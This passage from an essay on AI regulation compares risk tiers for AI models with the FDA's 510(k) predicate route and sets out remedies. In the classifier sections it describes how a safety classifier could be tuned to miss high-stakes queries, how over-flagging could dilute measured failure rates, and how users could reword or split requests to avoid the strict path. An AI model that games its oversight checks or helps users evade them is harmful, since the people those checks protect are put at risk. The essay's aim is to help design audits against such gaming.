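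These guidelines aren't binding, and a developer could probably still stay out of the high-risk tier by clearly excluding recruitment in every document, even if many customers used the system to rank applicants. The AI Act defines use outside the intended purpose as misuse, even when the developer could reasonably have foreseen it.

### Comparing a product with a convenient predecessor

A 510(k) submission compares a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate, which may have a predicate of its own. Small differences can add up along such a chain. If a regulator let each new version of an assistant fail up to 10% more often than the last, the tenth successor could fail 2.6 times as often as the original.

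The first predicates were devices already on sale in 1976. Nobody had systematically assessed whether each of them was safe and effective, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). A new device with no equivalent on the market went into Class III automatically, so finding a predicate could spare its maker the strictest review.

Some devices that were already in Class III avoided that review too. The US Government Accountability Office's *Medical Devices* (2009) found that in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 228 Class III submissions, covering 24 device types, through the 510(k) route and approved 170 original applications for premarket approval. Class III 510(k) submissions were more likely than those in lower classes to involve implants, life-sustaining devices or a significant risk to patients.

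These makers broke no rule. A temporary exception let older Class III types, and devices equivalent to them, use the easier route until the FDA either lowered their class or required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to make that choice for the remaining types. It finished in December 2019, according to the Government Accountability Office. An AI standard will probably need temporary exceptions too, for example for assistants already in use. Each should have an end date, after which the strict requirement applies even if the regulator has not made a decision.

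The Institute of Medicine concluded that the gap in cost and effort between the two routes encourages device makers to prefer 510(k). It also found that 510(k) could not become a reliable check on safety as long as devices were cleared for being equivalent to any earlier device, and recommended that Congress replace it. But the committee saw no public health crisis, and said the available data were too poor to show how safe cleared devices were.

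AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, said that the report's conclusions "do not deserve serious consideration", according to NEJM (2011). It also objected that the committee wanted to replace the current programme with an "untried, unproven, and unspecified" one, according to MD+DI. That complaint was reasonable, since the committee said that nobody yet had enough information to design the replacement. The FDA's device chief also opposed eliminating the programme.

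### Recalled predicates

Two studies published in January 2023 looked at what happens when the predicate itself has a recall. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covered the FDA's most serious recalls, which are called Class I even though Class I devices are the least risky. Of 156 devices with such a recall between 2017 and 2021, 127 had identifiable predicates, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Later devices that used a recalled device as a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

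Few of these makers could have known that their predicate was faulty, because only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had already been recalled when the FDA cleared the next device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. In the other cases, the two devices may have shared a fault that was discovered later. The study is therefore better evidence that faults pass from predicates to later devices than that makers deliberately pick bad predicates.

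Alexander Everhart and colleagues studied 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Devices with three or more predicates under an ongoing recall were about 81% more likely to be recalled themselves. Medical Xpress (2023) compares them with devices whose predicates had no ongoing recall, while MedTech Dive compares them with the average. Newer predicates were also associated with more recalls. However, Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, reported that only 6.1% of the 4,007 recalled devices cited a predicate with a recall of its own, so banning such predicates would have affected only a small share of the recalls.

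Schmitt also interviewed Eric Henry, who advises device companies at the law firm King & Spalding. Henry saw the studies as a warning to makers to keep watching their predicates, but didn't think they discredited the route. He fairly pointed out that companies often fix recalled products and that a later change may have caused the problem, so a recall doesn't prove that the original design was bad. He also said that a cleared predicate was a product deemed safe and effective. The Institute of Medicine disputes this, because clearance shows only that a device is as safe and effective as its own predicate.

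The FDA replied that fewer than 150 recalls had occurred in five years, compared with more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the route (Herper, 2023, *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*). At a little over 3,000 clearances a year, 120,000 devices represent about four decades of clearances, so comparing them with five years of recalls makes recalls look rarer than they are. The comparison also doesn't explain why devices with recalled predicates did so much worse than others.

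A stricter route doesn't prevent recalls either. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls. These devices are more dangerous to begin with, so their recall rate is weak evidence of how they would have fared under 510(k).

The FDA's draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, proposes modest remedies, including choosing predicates without a design-related recall and making that choice more transparent. The agency later put the final version on its list of guidance still "under construction". An AI standard can avoid most of the problem by requiring every version to be tested against the same fixed failure limit, however the previous version performed. This means more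 testing for honest developers, because they can't rely on an earlier version's results.

### Tuning the stakes classifier

Query tiers make a developer's careful wording less useful, because the tier depends on what the user asks rather than on what the developer wrote. The stakes classifier assigns the tier, and the developer builds, tunes and pays to run that classifier.

Suppose a developer raises the classifier's threshold, so that the miss rate rises from 5% to 20% and the false alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. The table assumes that the strict path uses ten times as much compute and that the ordinary path fails on 2.8% of the queries it receives by mistake.

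| | Original threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Queries flagged a day | 29,300 | 9,980 |
| False alarms a day | 19,800 | 1,980 |
| Extra compute | 26% | 9% |
| High-stakes queries missed a day | 500 | 2,000 |
| Serious harms a year from misses | 51 | 204 |

Almost everything customers and managers notice improves. Answers arrive sooner, fewer people have to answer unnecessary questions, and the computing bill falls. The extra 153 serious harms are scattered among millions of conversations, and few of the people harmed will connect the harm with a classifier. A developer could produce this result without meaning to cheat, just by giving users what they prefer, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its router.

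Flagging too many queries can also be a way to game the standard, if it measures failures among flagged queries. Suppose the assistant flags 9,500 high-stakes queries and 19,800 harmless ones. It fails on 0.05% of the high-stakes queries, nearly twice the limit, and on none of the harmless ones. Its failure rate across all flagged queries is then about 0.016%, which is well within the limit. The standard should therefore count failures among queries that independent reviewers have labelled high-stakes, whether or not the classifier flagged them.

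Users, too, may try to avoid the strict path by rewording a request to seem less serious or by splitting it into parts that look ordinary on their own. Classifying the whole conversation helps with both, but only partly, because the probes described earlier missed many more attacks when the attacks developed over several turns.

Most people who avoid the strict path on an insulin question probably want an answer without a delay or a lecture. If the path gave them a useful dose range quickly, they would have less reason to go around it. The limit on needless refusals thus also reduces gaming by users. It won't deter someone who intends harm, so the separate limit for attacks has to cover that case.

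### Judging what a product does

The most direct remedy for strategic wording and disclaimers is to classify a product by its behaviour. Crowell & Moring expect the FDA to look at substance and context rather than labels, and advise companies to reconsider tools they had considered outside the agency's jurisdiction. A regulator could ask for a random sample of answers from a health product, even one labelled educational, and check whether any states a dose the user could follow. If none of 299 answers does, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the product's answers do.

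Judging products by their behaviour would make tiers somewhat less predictable for honest developers. They can read their own label at the start of a project but can't sample the product's answers until it works, when a higher tier may disrupt the budget and launch date. The objective criteria and worked examples that the Chamber of Commerce requested would help, as would a preliminary ruling based on a prototype. Judging behaviour also does little about classifier tuning, because a sample of ordinary answers will contain few of the classifier's misses.

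### Putting doubtful cases in the higher tier

If products whose tier is in doubt go in the higher tier, a developer gains nothing by making a description vague. This rule doesn't stop clear but false descriptions, and it can create a lot of extra work. Suppose four developers each have a product whose tier is in doubt, and only one of the products belongs in the high tier. The other three developers would do a total of about 2,700 hours of unnecessary grading.

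The EU's rule that the highest applicable class prevails has a similar drawback, as COCIR's complaint about Class I shows. A regulator should therefore use the higher tier to settle real doubt, not to make up for badly drafted categories.

The rules for moving to a lower tier also need care. US device law put new devices without an equivalent in Class III, but makers could avoid this by finding a suitable predicate, which gave them a strong incentive to look for one. An AI developer that wants a lower tier should have to provide evidence about its own product, such as the sample of 299 answers, rather than just show that the product resembles something already in that tier.

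### Auditing unflagged traffic

An auditor can find evidence of classifier tuning in the queries that the classifier did not flag. About one unflagged query in 1,940 is high-stakes with the original threshold, compared with about one in 495 with the raised one. In a random sample of 5,000 unflagged queries, the auditor would expect to find two or three high-stakes ones with the original threshold and about ten with the raised one. If the auditor investigates whenever the sample contains seven or more, they will detect the raised threshold about 88% of the time and wrongly investigate the original one about 2% of the time.

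Reviewing the sample at a minute per query takes about 83 hours, which is manageable for a large developer but a burden for a small one. The auditor has to draw the sample from complete records, or the developer could leave out the worst cases. Proof of which path each query took would help, but it can't show whether the classifier should have flagged the query.

The larger drawback is the loss of privacy, since strangers would read thousands of messages from people who asked about ordinary things. Removing names helps, though other details in a message can identify its writer. A second model could screen the queries first and pass only suspicious ones to a person. But if that model made the same mistakes as the classifier, it would approve the queries that the audit is meant to find.

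### Registering exemptions in public

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act required developers who claim the Article 6(3) exemption to register the system in an EU database. A public entry discourages developers from quietly exempting their systems, because rivals, journalists and patients can compare the claim with the product. OnlineDoctor's lawsuit against Dermanostic shows that competitors will challenge a risk class they consider too low. It also shows that an honest company may have to defend itself in court against a rival with its own reasons to sue.

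For query tiers, a register could list the topics the developer treats as ordinary, the classifier's measured miss rate and the date of each change to its threshold. Outsiders could then see a sudden fall in the share of flagged queries. The entry shouldn't reveal the classifier's exact rules, because users could use them to evade it. Registration costs little compared with testing, but it works only if someone checks the entries, because a developer could register a false miss rate.

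### Setting penalties

A penalty deters gaming if the expected fine is larger than the saving:

fine > saving ÷ chance of detection

If a clinician costs $150 an hour, a developer saves about $135,000 in grading by placing a high-stakes product in the ordinary tier. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $1.35 million to deter this. The total saving would be larger, because the developer also launches months earlier and may avoid running a strict path. Better audits allow smaller fines, since doubling the chance of detection halves the fine needed.

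Penalties can deter every tactic described here, but large ones also frighten developers who might make an honest mistake about an unclear boundary. Some would put harmless products in the high tier to be safe, or not launch them. A regulator could limit this by reserving the largest fines for developers who hid or misstated facts. A developer who disclosed how the product behaves and gave a plausible reason for choosing the lower tier would only have to run the missing tests and limit the number of users until the product passed.
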